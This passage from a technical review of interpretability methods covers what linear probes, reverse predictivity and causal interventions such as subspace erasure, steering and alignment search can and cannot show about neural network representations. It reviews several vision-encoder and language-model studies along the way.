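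A probe for truth trained only on statements by Alice worked well on statements by Bob, even though the finding seems to imply that linear probes should generalise very badly. The probe cannot distinguish the direction for truth from the direction for "truth XOR Bob" using Alice's statements alone, so if both directions were equally strong, as at $c = 1$, it would fall to chance on Bob's statements. A probe trained on statements without "not" did worse on statements with it.

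This is probably because the XOR direction is weak. The speaker and the word "not" each appeared among the top three principal components, but their XOR became visible only from about the sixth, which corresponds to a small positive $c$. At $c = 0.1$, the XOR is perfectly readable without noise, yet a probe's output in a new condition is still 98% as large as in training.

A list of everything a linear probe can read is a poor guide to what a model stores. Thirty yes-or-no features can be combined by XOR in more than a billion ways. Even if probes could read many of these combinations, most might be weak by-products of far fewer features. Reporting how strongly the activations vary along a probe's direction, and whether the probe generalises across conditions, would help distinguish the by-products from the features that produce them.

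### Global geometry in 26 vision encoders

Researchers often summarise a layer's geometry in a single number, assuming that a representation is better when its activations spread evenly over many directions. In *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, Chung and Kim (2026) tested whether such numbers predict compositional binding, which means representing both which parts are in a scene and how they go together. They compared 26 pretrained image encoders, including CLIP models and networks trained without labels.

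The test images showed simple shapes in different positions, such as a circle to the left of a square. The encoder had to match a query image to the one with the same arrangement, among distractors that showed the same shapes in other positions. The query and the matching image shared no colours. For the single-encoder measures, Chung and Kim used photographs from ImageNet. Isotropy here is the share of variance outside the top principal component.

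| Measure | Correlation with binding accuracy |
|---|---|
| participation ratio | 0.10 |
| isotropy | 0.11 |
| isotropy among each image's nearest neighbours | 0.02 |
| Jacobian effective rank | 0.69 |

None of the first three correlations was significant. For example, two versions of the ConvNeXt classifier had very different isotropy scores (0.22 and 0.89) but similar binding scores (14.6% and 16.0%).

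Chung and Kim also compared encoders in pairs, using 200 images from the binding task. Encoders with similar geometry did not tend to have similar binding accuracy. Differences in geometry had a correlation with differences in accuracy of 0.01 when measured by CKA and 0.14 when measured by Procrustes distance, and neither correlation was significant. Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of activations remain after the best rotation.

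The Jacobian effective rank predicted binding better. The Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output changes when each input pixel changes slightly. Its singular values measure how strongly the encoder responds to different directions of change in the image, and the effective rank applies the participation-ratio formula to them. A high effective rank means the encoder responds with similar strength to many kinds of small change.

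Differences in architecture may partly explain this positive result. The three encoders with the best binding scores also had the three highest effective ranks, and they were the only ones built on the ResNet-50 design. Across the other 23 encoders, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.46. Chung and Kim controlled for parameter count and activation vector length, but not for this difference in design. Their best supporting evidence is a separate test of 13 CLIP models on natural images and captions, where the correlation was again 0.69.

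The study is less informative about whether the encoders hold the binding information. Chung and Kim scored binding by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two activation vectors, and did not train a probe. They acknowledge that a low score doesn't show that the information is absent. A trained linear probe could give more weight to a direction that encodes position and ignore the directions that dominate the cosine. Without such a probe, their suggestion that pretraining determines whether binding is linearly accessible also remains untested.

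Cosine similarity is also a geometric quantity, so the angles between the task images completely determine every binding score. Geometry is therefore relevant to binding, but the result shows that averages over a broad set of photographs miss the particular angles the task depends on.

The chance level is also unclear. Chung and Kim give it as 25% but describe CLIP's 13% as near chance. If 25% is correct, 21 of the 26 encoders scored below chance, some far below. Scores that low would mean the encoders systematically placed the query closer to a distractor, perhaps because the distractors shared something else with it. Such a systematic error could itself contain usable information about the arrangement.

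### Matching the measure to the claim

| Claim about a layer | Measure | What the measure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| it contains information about a feature | the best available readout's lower bound in bits | how easily another readout could extract it |
| a linear readout can recover the feature | a linear probe's held-out score, trained on all conditions | whether the direction is the same in every context |
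| it supports many different linear decisions | shattering dimensionality for a stated set of conditions | which decisions the network learned to make |
| it keeps many categories separate | manifold capacity, per unit | how well it encodes differences within a category |
| a feature keeps its direction in new contexts | cross-condition generalisation | whether a probe trained on all contexts would succeed |
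| it arranges the same stimuli as another layer does | distance matrices or CKA | whether weak but readable features differ |
| its variance is spread over many directions | participation ratio | what those directions encode |

Suppose a new training method raises a linear probe's accuracy on sentiment from 70% to 90%. This supports the claim that sentiment has become more linearly accessible, but the layer could have lost other groupings in the process. Showing that the method increased capacity would require comparing the two networks' shattering dimensionality or manifold capacity, with the same inputs and number of units. None of these measures is enough to show that more of the layer's activity now reflects sentiment, because a feature can be perfectly readable from a tiny share of the variance. Reverse predictivity, covered in the next section, addresses that question by predicting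 the units from the feature.

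## Measuring how much of a layer a decoded feature occupies

A linear probe can recover features perfectly whether they account for most of a layer's variance or very little of it. For example, a layer might have 768 units, the first two of which equal two independent features with a variance of 1 each. If the other 766 units have a variance of 0.0001 each, the features account for 96% of the total variance. If those units instead have a variance of 1 each and are uncorrelated with the features, the features account for 0.26%. An unpenalised probe has an R² of 1 in both cases.

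The 766 units in the second layer could all be nonlinear functions of the same two features, such as squares and cosines, and so carry nothing new. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt call the first kind of layer a linear world model of the features, because the features are its main directions of variation. They call the second kind a kernel machine, after a family of methods that predict from similarities between inputs.

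### Why a wide random layer decodes so much

A layer of the second kind can arise without any training. Suppose each unit computes some function $\psi_\omega(x)$ of the input, such as the cosine of a weighted sum, with random parameters $\omega$. Imagine an infinitely wide layer with a unit for every possible $\omega$. If a feature $s(x)$ is smooth enough, some weighting $\beta(\omega)$ of all these units averages out to exactly that feature:

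$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\beta(\omega)\,\psi_\omega(x)\right].$$

A real layer with $d$ units is a random sample of units from the infinite layer. A probe that gives unit $i$ the weight $\beta(\omega_i)/d$ computes a sample average, which gets closer to the true average as $d$ grows. If no unit's output exceeds $K$ in absolute value and the average of $\beta^2$ is at most $B$, the expected squared error is at most $K^2B/d$. With $K = 1$ and $B = 10$, this error is at most 0.01 for a layer of 1,000 random units.

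Rahimi and Recht (2007) deliberately used this effect in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*. They passed data through random functions and trained only a linear model on the outputs, and that model beat the best large-scale kernel machines of the time. Researchers call these outputs "random features", although they are units in this report's sense.

$B$ can be enormous. According to *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks* (2019), the number of random units or the size of the weights needed to approximate even a single ReLU neuron can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Sun and Gilbert (2018), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, proved that functions built by composing simpler ones are much harder for random ReLU units to approximate. A probe can decode almost any smooth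 feature from a wide enough random layer, but only an experiment can show whether 768 units are enough for a particular feature.

### Three measurements

Reverse predictivity runs the regression backwards, from the features to the units. The researcher predicts every unit's activation from the list of features by least squares, adds up the squared errors over all units and compares the sum with the layer's total variance:

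$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - As - \mu\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathbb{E}h\rVert^2},$$

where $s$ is the list of features and $A$ and $\mu$ are the fitted weights and intercepts. The two layers above score 0.96 and 0.0026. Rotating a layer leaves reverse R² unchanged, but stretching one direction changes it, so it measures geometry. The ordinary probe's score is called forward R² in this literature.

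Reverse R² has a ceiling that depends on the layer. A linear function of $r$ independent features can vary in at most $r$ dimensions, so it can't account for more variance than the top $r$ principal components contain. If $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are the components' variances in descending order,

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_r}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_d}.$$

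Dividing reverse R² by $C_r$ gives the features' share of what they could have reached.

Spectral concentration measures how closely the features align with the leading components. It is calculated by keeping only the top $r$ components, rescaling each to the same variance and recalculating reverse R². The result is the fraction of a component's variance that the features predict, averaged over those $r$ components.

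Two hypothetical layers with one feature each show why no single number is enough to describe how much of a layer a feature occupies. In layer A, the largest component has a variance of 10 and is unrelated to the feature, which is a second component with a variance of 1. In layer B, the feature is the largest component, with a variance of 1.1, and 99 unrelated components have a variance of 1 each.

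| Layer | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0 |
| B | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1 | 1 |

Reverse R² is eight times higher in A than in B, and the feature is clearly secondary in A. The other two measures have perfect scores in B, where 99% of the variance is unrelated to the feature.

The third measurement is transfer, a form of cross-condition generalisation, which tests the probe on images in a different drawing style from the one it was trained on. Kutluozen and colleagues treat high scores on all three measurements as necessary for a linear world model of the listed features. Low scores rule out such a model, but high scores don't prove that there is one.

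### A simulation with known features

To check the measurements, Kutluozen and colleagues drew two feature values at random, turned them into 256 numbers with a fixed set of random cosine functions, and fed these to small ReLU networks. They left some networks at their random initial weights and trained others to output the two values through a linear readout, with or without weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

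With about 100 units, the random networks already had a forward R² of nearly 1. The table gives the results for 1,024 units.

| Network | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Ceiling | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained, with the penalty | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| trained, without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.80 | near 1 |
| random | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

Their explanation for the first two rows is that reading a feature from a weak direction takes large weights, which the penalty discourages. The network can keep those weights small by giving the feature more variance. This is plausible, but the penalty covered every weight in the network, so the simulation doesn't isolate the readout's contribution.

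The random network's results do not fit the theory neatly. Its reverse R² is low but reaches about four-fifths of its ceiling, and the features predict 71% of the variance in the layer's two leading components. Those components contain only a quarter of the layer's total variance, and the rest is spread over hundreds of smaller ones. The features therefore dominate the main directions of this random layer, which is not expected of a kernel machine.

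### Cartoon scenes in two styles

Kutluozen and colleagues then studied DINOv3, an image encoder trained without labels. They generated 10,000 cartoon scenes with four people and two animals, and drew each scene in an underwater style and a Western style. The features were the 12 coordinates of the figures' positions.

A linear probe on the base-size encoder's 768-number summary vector recovered the positions with an average R² of 0.88, compared with 0.33 for an untrained copy. Much of that gap arose because both probes used the same ridge penalty, even though the untrained activations had far less variance. With a cross-validated penalty, the probe on the untrained copy reached 0.66.

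Reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained encoder and 0.02 for the untrained one. In the underwater style, the positions reached 35% of their ceiling after training and 5% before. Capturing 90% of the position-related variance took 17 principal components in the trained encoder and 55 to 59 in the untrained copies.

This is less impressive given the same measurements on the raw pixels. The figures for the two encoders here are averages over both styles, computed with the cross-validated penalty.

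| Input to the measurements | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained DINOv3 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| untrained DINOv3 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| pixels, at 32 × 32 | 0.995 | 0.17 | 0.42 |

Positions are easier to decode from the pixels than from DINOv3, and they account for about as much of the variance in the pixels. The untrained transformer had largely scrambled this structure and training restored it, but DINOv3's summary vector does not give positions a larger share of the variance than the image did. The evidence for a larger share is stronger for the average of DINOv3's patch vectors, which describe small regions of the image, with a reverse R² of 0.28 and 47% of the ceiling.

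The transfer test used these averaged patch vectors. Within one style, the probe's predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.91 for the trained encoder and 0.51 for the untrained one. Across styles, the correlations fell to 0.65 and 0.23, so the trained encoder's lead stayed almost the same. Kutluozen and colleagues consider this the strongest sign that DINOv3 learned position itself.

Correlation does not reflect errors of scale, though. Rescaling the predictions from the summary vector using half of the new style's images gave an R² of only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. Not every encoder benefited from training, either. Trained CLIP transferred barely better than untrained CLIP (0.34 against 0.31), and a trained ResNet-50 did worse than an untrained one (0.27 against 0.46).

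Within the DINOv3 family, forward R² rose from 0.855 in the smallest model to 0.914 in the largest, while reverse R² fell from 0.257 to 0.169. Reverse R² as a share of its ceiling also fell, from 0.38 to 0.26. Larger encoders probably represent more things besides position, so position takes up a smaller share of the layer even though it is easier to read. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the two scores can move in opposite directions.

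### Images that favour the untrained network

On three standard sets of simpler images, reverse R² was higher for untrained copies of DINOv3 than for the trained model. The trained model's value comes first in each cell.

| Images | Forward R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, flat shapes | 0.42 / 0.16 | 0.09 / 0.61 | 0.11 / 0.74 |
| 3D Shapes, one object in a coloured room | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.11 / 0.67 | 0.15 / 0.72 |
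| MPI3D, a robot arm | 0.85 / 0.61 | 0.19 / 0.40 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

A few features account for most of the variation among images this plain. The raw pixels of 3D Shapes have a reverse R² of 0.84, so an untrained network whose activations stay close to its input also scores high. On MPI3D, accounting for the ceiling changes the conclusion, because the untrained copies had almost all their variance in the top few components and so could have reached a much higher score.

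The reverse score also depends on how the features are coded as numbers. Kutluozen and colleagues normally coded cyclic features such as hue as points on a circle. When they coded every feature as a plain number instead, trained DINOv3 went from 0.56 below its untrained copies on 3D Shapes to 0.08 above them. The difference changed sign in two of six combinations of encoder and dataset. They conclude that a reverse score is meaningful only for a fully specified list of features and shouldn't be used to grade encoders.

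The result was clearer for photographs. On 20,000 celebrity portraits with 40 yes-or-no labels, such as whether the person wears glasses, the trained encoders reached 28% to 36% of their ceiling, while the untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

### What a small share can mean

A feature with little variance can still matter a lot to the network. In the earlier layer with a strong signal $u$ and a weak trace of $s$, $s$ accounts for only 1% of the variance, yet the next layer could read it exactly. Only interventions can show how much the network relies on $s$.

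Superposition makes each feature's share of the variance even smaller. In the layer that stores a million yes-or-no features in 4,096 units, each feature accounts for about a millionth of the variance, or 0.4% of the ceiling for a single feature. The code is linear and a simple linear readout detects each feature almost perfectly, but anyone who listed only a few of the features would conclude that the layer was a kernel machine.

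Reverse R² also understates how much of a layer a feature occupies when the feature's code is curved. If a layer encodes only the seven days of the week, arranged on a circle, the day's number from 0 to 6 has a reverse R² of 0.33. Replacing that number with the sine and cosine of the day's angle raises the reverse R² to 1.

A feature's share of the variance also depends on the inputs. If a layer encodes position linearly and a researcher lets the figures move twice as far, the variance due to position quadruples, although the network is the same. In a language model's residual stream, a few dimensions with extreme values could account for most of the total variance, and a feature's share would then depend largely on whether it was encoded in those dimensions.

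These objections limit what we can conclude from a low score, but we still need a measure other than the probe score. Forward R² was 1.00 for all three simulated networks, so it could not distinguish them.

### Between brains and models

Reverse predictivity comes from neuroscience, where researchers had long judged vision models by how well they predict neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) instead predicted the models' units from neurons recorded in macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area that supports object recognition. The monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and 300 more in other styles, such as outlines and drawings (York University, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence*, 2026).

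Models that explained about 50% of the neurons' variance often contained units that the neurons could not predict. Between two monkeys, by contrast, prediction worked about equally well in both directions. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, takes the asymmetry between models and neurons to mean that the models represent more dimensions than the brain does.

The comparison between monkeys makes it unlikely that noisy recordings alone explain the asymmetry. But a model can have far more units than an experiment has neurons, which gives the units an advantage as predictors, so a fair test has to use equal numbers of both. Muzellec and Kar's software, *Reverse Predictivity* (available on PyPI), can use random subsets of the neurons. Even then, a low score shows only that a linear readout of the recorded neurons misses something.

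Some evidence suggests that the predictable units are the more important ones. Muzellec and Kar (2025) found in *Beyond One-Way Mapping* that the units best predicted from the neurons were better than the worst-predicted units at predicting how well humans and macaques told objects apart.

Scores from brain studies are not comparable with those for DINOv3. Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski (2026), in *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, describe the usual calculation, which averages the explained variance of each unit. This gives a nearly silent unit as much weight as a very active one, and it makes the score depend on the neuron axes. For example, if one unit has a variance of 100 and is fully predictable, and another has a variance of 1 and is unpredictable, the average is 50%. After a 45-degree rotation of the two, each unit is 99%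 predictable, so the average is 99%. Pooling the variance gives 99% in both cases.

Kostousov and colleagues also raised reverse predictivity from 12% to 29% by training an image model with a penalty that made its variance fall off more steeply from one principal component to the next. The layer's participation ratio dropped, which suggests that the model became more predictable partly because it had fewer dimensions to predict.

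Their own figures suggest that forward predictivity fell by more than the modest amount they describe. Their combined score, the harmonic mean of the two directions, rose from about 20% to 31%, which requires forward predictivity to have fallen from around 50% or more to roughly 33%.

A single percentage in either direction also doesn't show which dimensions a prediction recovers. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) instead proposes a profile of how well a model recovers each reproducible response dimension. It identifies these dimensions from repeated brain scans and uses predictions from other people's brains as the reference.

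### Reporting the share alongside the accuracy

High forward R² with a low reverse R² supports the claim that a feature is linearly accessible. It doesn't support the stronger claim, common in work on "world models", that the network organises its activations around that feature. A study that wants to make the second claim needs more than a probe score:

- the full list of features and how each one is coded, with the scores under at least one other reasonable coding;
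- reverse R² next to its ceiling and the participation ratio, since the ratio to the ceiling can be perfect when the share is tiny;
- spectral concentration at $m = r$, where $m$ is the number of components kept. The score falls at larger $m$ even for an exact linear world model with a little noise, so a falling curve is not evidence against one;
- the same numbers for untrained copies and for the raw input, with the penalty chosen separately for each;
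- transfer to a condition that changes the input but not the features, as a correlation and as an R² after rescaling.

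## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A linear probe can recover a feature perfectly from a layer even if the feature has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix $M$, and changing the feature moves the activations along a direction $a$. If $Ma = 0$, the change disappears at that step and the network doesn't use the feature. In a transformer, the residual stream carries the change further, so the feature is unused only if every later layer and the output are also unaffected by it.

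A network can also use information that a linear probe misses. If a network computes the XOR of $s_1$ and $s_2$ with two ReLU neurons, its output depends entirely on whether $s_1$ and $s_2$ agree, but a linear probe for agreement finds nothing in the layer before those neurons.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that an internal state represents a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. Testing the second requires an intervention, which changes the activations and lets the rest of the network run. Like a probe, every intervention relies on an assumption about the form of the code.

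### Silencing single units

The simplest intervention replaces one unit's activation with zero, or with its average over a dataset, and measures how the output changes. The average is often safer, because zero may be a value the unit rarely takes. This test assumes an axis-aligned code, in which individual units represent individual features.

It fails badly on the earlier layer that spreads 1,024 features evenly over 1,024 units. The next layer can read feature $i$ as

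$$s_i = \frac{1}{32}\sum_{j=1}^{1024} \varepsilon_{ij}\,h_j .$$

Silencing one unit typically shifts this reading by 0.03, while the feature is +1 or −1. Even silencing half of the units leaves the sign correct 84% of the time. Someone silencing units one by one would conclude that the network ignores the feature, even though its output might depend on it completely.

Similarly, in real networks, silencing the largest Pythia model's French neuron, or any one of the six neurons that promote vowels after "an", changed very little. A code spread over many units would explain this, but so would spare copies of the feature elsewhere in the network. Choosing the units by probe score doesn't solve the problem, since the ranking that usually did worse in Antverg and Belinkov's probing tests did best in most of their interventions.

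### Erasing a linear subspace

Erasure removes a direction instead of a unit, so it works equally well on rotated codes. Elazar and colleagues named one version amnesic probing in 2021. The researcher trains a linear probe with weights $w$, removes its direction from every activation vector,

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w\cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w ,$$

and trains a new probe on the result. They repeat this until a new probe does no better than guessing, then run the rest of the network on the erased activations. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage any removal would do.

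LEACE, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, does the job in one step. For a feature with a single number or two categories, let $a$ be the pattern, the covariance of each unit with the feature, and let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. The erased vector is

$$h' = h - \frac{a^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{a^\top \Sigma^{-1}a}\;a .$$

The fraction is the best linear filter's reading of the feature, and the method subtracts that amount along the pattern. Afterwards no unit covaries with the feature, so a linear probe can't get a lower loss than a constant guess.

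Both methods assume that the network reads the feature linearly. Suppose three units hold $s$, $t$ and $ts$, where $t$ is an unrelated value of +1 or −1. LEACE deletes the first unit's signal and leaves the other two unchanged, because neither covaries with $s$. But their product is $s$, and two ReLU neurons in the next layer can recover it. If the network recovers $s$ this way, its output won't change, and the experiment will wrongly suggest that it didn't use $s$. A nonlinear probe may find the remaining information, as Steier's decision trees did, but its score doesn't show that the network uses it.

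In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) tested how thoroughly these methods work in BERT. The task was to choose between a singular and a plural verb, as in "the boy with the keys locks the door". The verb should agree with the subject ("boy"), not with the noun just before it ("keys").

They trained separate validation probes for both properties and applied them to the altered activations. Completeness measures whether the intervention did what it should to the subject's number. Selectivity measures how little it changed the other noun's number (the word has a different meaning in control tasks). Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two. These are the final-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting:

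| Intervention | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | erases linear directions | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | erases a linear subspace | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | moves the vector to the opposite value, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | moves it to the opposite value, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

INLP is the repeated procedure described above. For a feature with two values, an erasure is complete if the validation probe gives each value a probability of 0.5. A score of 0.33 means the probe still gave one value a probability of about 0.83 on average.

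Nonlinear traces probably don't explain this, because linear validation probes showed the same trends. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasure itself is the problem. No English sentence has a subject without a number, so the erased activations correspond to no real input, and the validation probes were never trained on anything like them. The completeness score also has a weakness, because it would be low if a probe gave the same confident answer for every erased vector, even though those vectors would hold no information about the subject's number.

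AlterRep uses the same linear classifiers as INLP, but its results are strikingly different. Before any intervention, BERT chose the right verb 98.62% of the time. At most settings of AlterRep, accuracy fell by almost 100 percentage points, so the model chose the wrong form nearly every time. This is much better evidence that BERT uses what the classifiers read than a fall to 50%, which general damage could also cause.

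Nonlinear methods such as FGSM were more reliable than AlterRep in layers 1 to 9, but less reliable in layers 10 to 12. This could mean that BERT's code for number becomes more linear with depth, although the evidence covers only one model and two properties. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes that, in general, a more powerful intervention may transform a feature more completely but may also damage others, which makes any change in behaviour harder to attribute.

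### Adding a direction

Steering adds a vector $d$ to the activations, usually the difference of means. It assumes the same shift works for every input. This assumption fails when a network represents the days of the week on a circle, because the vector from Monday to Tuesday would not move Thursday to Friday.

A good probe score doesn't guarantee that steering will work. In their survey, Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it. They credit Park and colleagues with showing that the two claims coincide under a suitable definition of angles, but that analysis covers only a model's last layer.

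Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a way to predict the outcome of steering at any layer. The main predictor was the logit lens, which requires no training. It applies a model's own output matrix to an earlier layer's activations and checks whether the most likely next token is correct. Billa also trained a small MLP to correct the activations before applying the output matrix, and called the difference in accuracy between the two methods the probe gap.

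In five models, the best logit-lens accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the strongest steering effect across 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia. Some of the correlation comes from concepts for which both numbers were near zero. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in the other two, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B.

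In Gemma-2-2B, steering raised the probability of the target word by 0.20 for continents, where the logit lens had an accuracy of 0.41. For odd and even numbers, the logit lens had an accuracy of 0.27, but steering raised the probability by less than 0.01. This happens because the output matrix responds to the added vector roughly independently of the rest of its input. When the vector for odd and even numbers is passed through that matrix, the target word ranks below 13,000 others.

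The probe gap helps explain failures, but it doesn't help predict successes. For sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday", the MLP found the next word with 91% accuracy at layer 5. The logit lens found nothing until layer 18, and steering at layer 13 had no effect. Billa takes a large gap as a sign of a nonlinear code.

That conclusion is too strong, because the gap is between a trained nonlinear readout and an untrained linear one. For geography questions at layer 22, a trained linear correction with a constant shift raised accuracy from 0.26 to 0.70. A linear readout could therefore recover much of what the logit lens missed there.

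Billa also found that ordinary linear probes were a poor guide to steering. The probes were more than 93% accurate at every layer. But for sequences, steering at the probe's best layer raised the target's probability by only 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the layer where steering worked best. The 93% accuracy may mean little, since only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the target answer, and always answering "no" would have been right 98% of the time.

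Successful steering near the output is weaker evidence that the network uses a concept than it seems. Adding the vector may simply make a particular word more likely, whether or not the network normally uses the concept to produce that word.

### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

A swap takes the feature's value from another input, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent one. The rotated code with two units shows why the choice of axes matters. Suppose the aim is to change $s_1$ alone. The base input has $s_1 = s_2 = +1$ and activations (0, √2), and the source input has $s_1 = s_2 = -1$ and activations (0, −√2).

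| What the researcher swaps | New activations | $s_1$ | $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | (0, √2) | +1 | +1 |
| unit 2 | (0, −√2) | −1 | −1 |
| the component along $s_1$'s direction | (−√2, 0) | −1 | +1 |

Swapping the first unit does nothing, and swapping the second changes both features. Only the swap along the right direction isolates $s_1$.

Distributed alignment search, from Geiger and colleagues (2024), learns that direction or subspace from the network's behaviour:

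1. Write down an algorithm that might describe the network, and choose one of its intermediate variables.
2. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions, $k$, that the variable may occupy. Start with any rotation $R$.
3. Run a base input and a source input. Rotate both activation vectors, replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base with those of the source, and rotate back:
$$h' = R^\top\big(D R\,h_{\text{source}} + (I-D)R\,h_{\text{base}}\big),$$
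where $D$ keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the rest to zero.
4. Let the network finish from $h'$. Compare its output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust $R$ to reduce the error. The network's weights stay frozen.
5. Score new pairs of inputs. The share on which the network and the algorithm agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Geiger and colleagues' main example was a small network that received four objects and answered "yes" if the first two and the last two both matched, or if neither pair did. Their proposed algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two answers. They report that no sets of neurons behaved like these intermediate answers, but that they found subspaces that did by rotating the activation space.

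### When the map can be nonlinear

Rotation assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. To find other codes, a researcher could replace $R$ with any invertible function and swap coordinates in the same way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without limits on this function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm. Their theorem has five conditions:

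1. The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the correct answers on the task.

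The second condition lets the function identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables itself and put each in its own coordinate. The spare units hold the remaining information. The third condition guarantees that, after a swap, some activation vector produces the answer the algorithm requires, and the inverse function can supply that vector. The network doesn't need to compute any of the intermediate variables.

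Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such functions. On the matching task, swapping individual neurons generally gave the worst results. Rotations worked well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Using an invertible neural network as the map gave nearly perfect accuracy in all three layers, so the apparent difference between layers disappeared. The same kind of map reached more than 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

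They also tested Pythia language models on sentences such as "Ana and Ben went out, and Ben gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Ana". The variable was the order of the names. The nonlinear map, which could swap half of the layer's coordinates, reached 100% on untrained models of every size they tested. It also aligned the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task and so don't meet the theorem's fifth condition.

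The exception was an algorithm for the matching task in which a variable simply copied the first object. Its score stayed at about 50%, even with the nonlinear map. The map fitted more than 99% of the training examples when there were 1,000, but no more than 55% when there were 1.28 million. The theorem shows that a suitable function exists, but it doesn't show that the function can be learned from data.

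A flexible map used in an intervention raises the same problem as a flexible probe, because some of the computation may happen in the map. The map can also find activations that will force the desired output. So although an intervention changes the network's behaviour, it may not be stronger evidence than a probe score. Sutter and colleagues also compare flexible maps with flexible probes, and they note that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts had already applied control tasks to swaps.

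### Replies to the dilemma

Sutter and colleagues regard their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, so the obvious check is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. Their main language experiment tested the map on new sentences that reused names from training. When they used different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model, but it was still perfect on the trained model, where a rotation also did reasonably well. The test sentences with familiar names had not distinguished the two models.

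Raising the map's flexibility in steps also helps. With an eight-layer map, accuracy on the 410-million-parameter model was nearly perfect throughout the model's training. One- and two-layer maps reached that level only later, and rotations came close only at the end, roughly following the model's own ability. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests a linear code but can't formally justify the inference. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even they may learn part of the task.

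Another response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger and colleagues wrote in August 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable with a nonlinear code in a pretrained large language model. That is only weak evidence against such codes, since most searches have used linear methods. Geiger and colleagues connect the choice of maps to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, under loose enough rules, almost any physical system would count as running almost any program. They think the choice should depend on what the explanation is for, particularly on whether it generalises and predicts. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents a variable.

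*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that linear maps can also mislead, by joining a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Suppose a unit $g$ is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and has no outgoing weights. Another unit, $n$, makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Every subject in this example is singular, so $n = -1$ throughout.

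The invertible linear map $(g, n) \to (g,\, n-g)$, where $g$ is gender and $n$ is number, sends "the man" to (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with the +1 from "the woman" and mapping back gives $g = 1$ and $n = 1$, so the verb becomes plural. The swap makes gender appear to control the verb's number, although the network never uses $g$.

Running the model normally would show that this hypothesis is false, because the model correctly continues "the woman" with "is". Two-digit addition is a harder case. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of such sums right, and a variable for carrying the one is a plausible part of its method. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions in which swaps changed the tens digit as predicted.

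But when the researchers deleted those two dimensions, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. Within those two dimensions, the direction that separated the inputs was also perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, where the feature was real, the two directions were aligned.

The deletion test has the same weakness as the other removal tests. If the model stored the carry in several places, deleting one copy would also have little effect, and *Parasite Features* acknowledges that language models can compensate for missing components. The geometry and the small drop together make a stronger case against these two dimensions than the drop alone.

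Researchers also disagree about what makes a swap misleading. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues criticised swaps that rely on directions that later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues replied that a real feature can lie partly along such directions.

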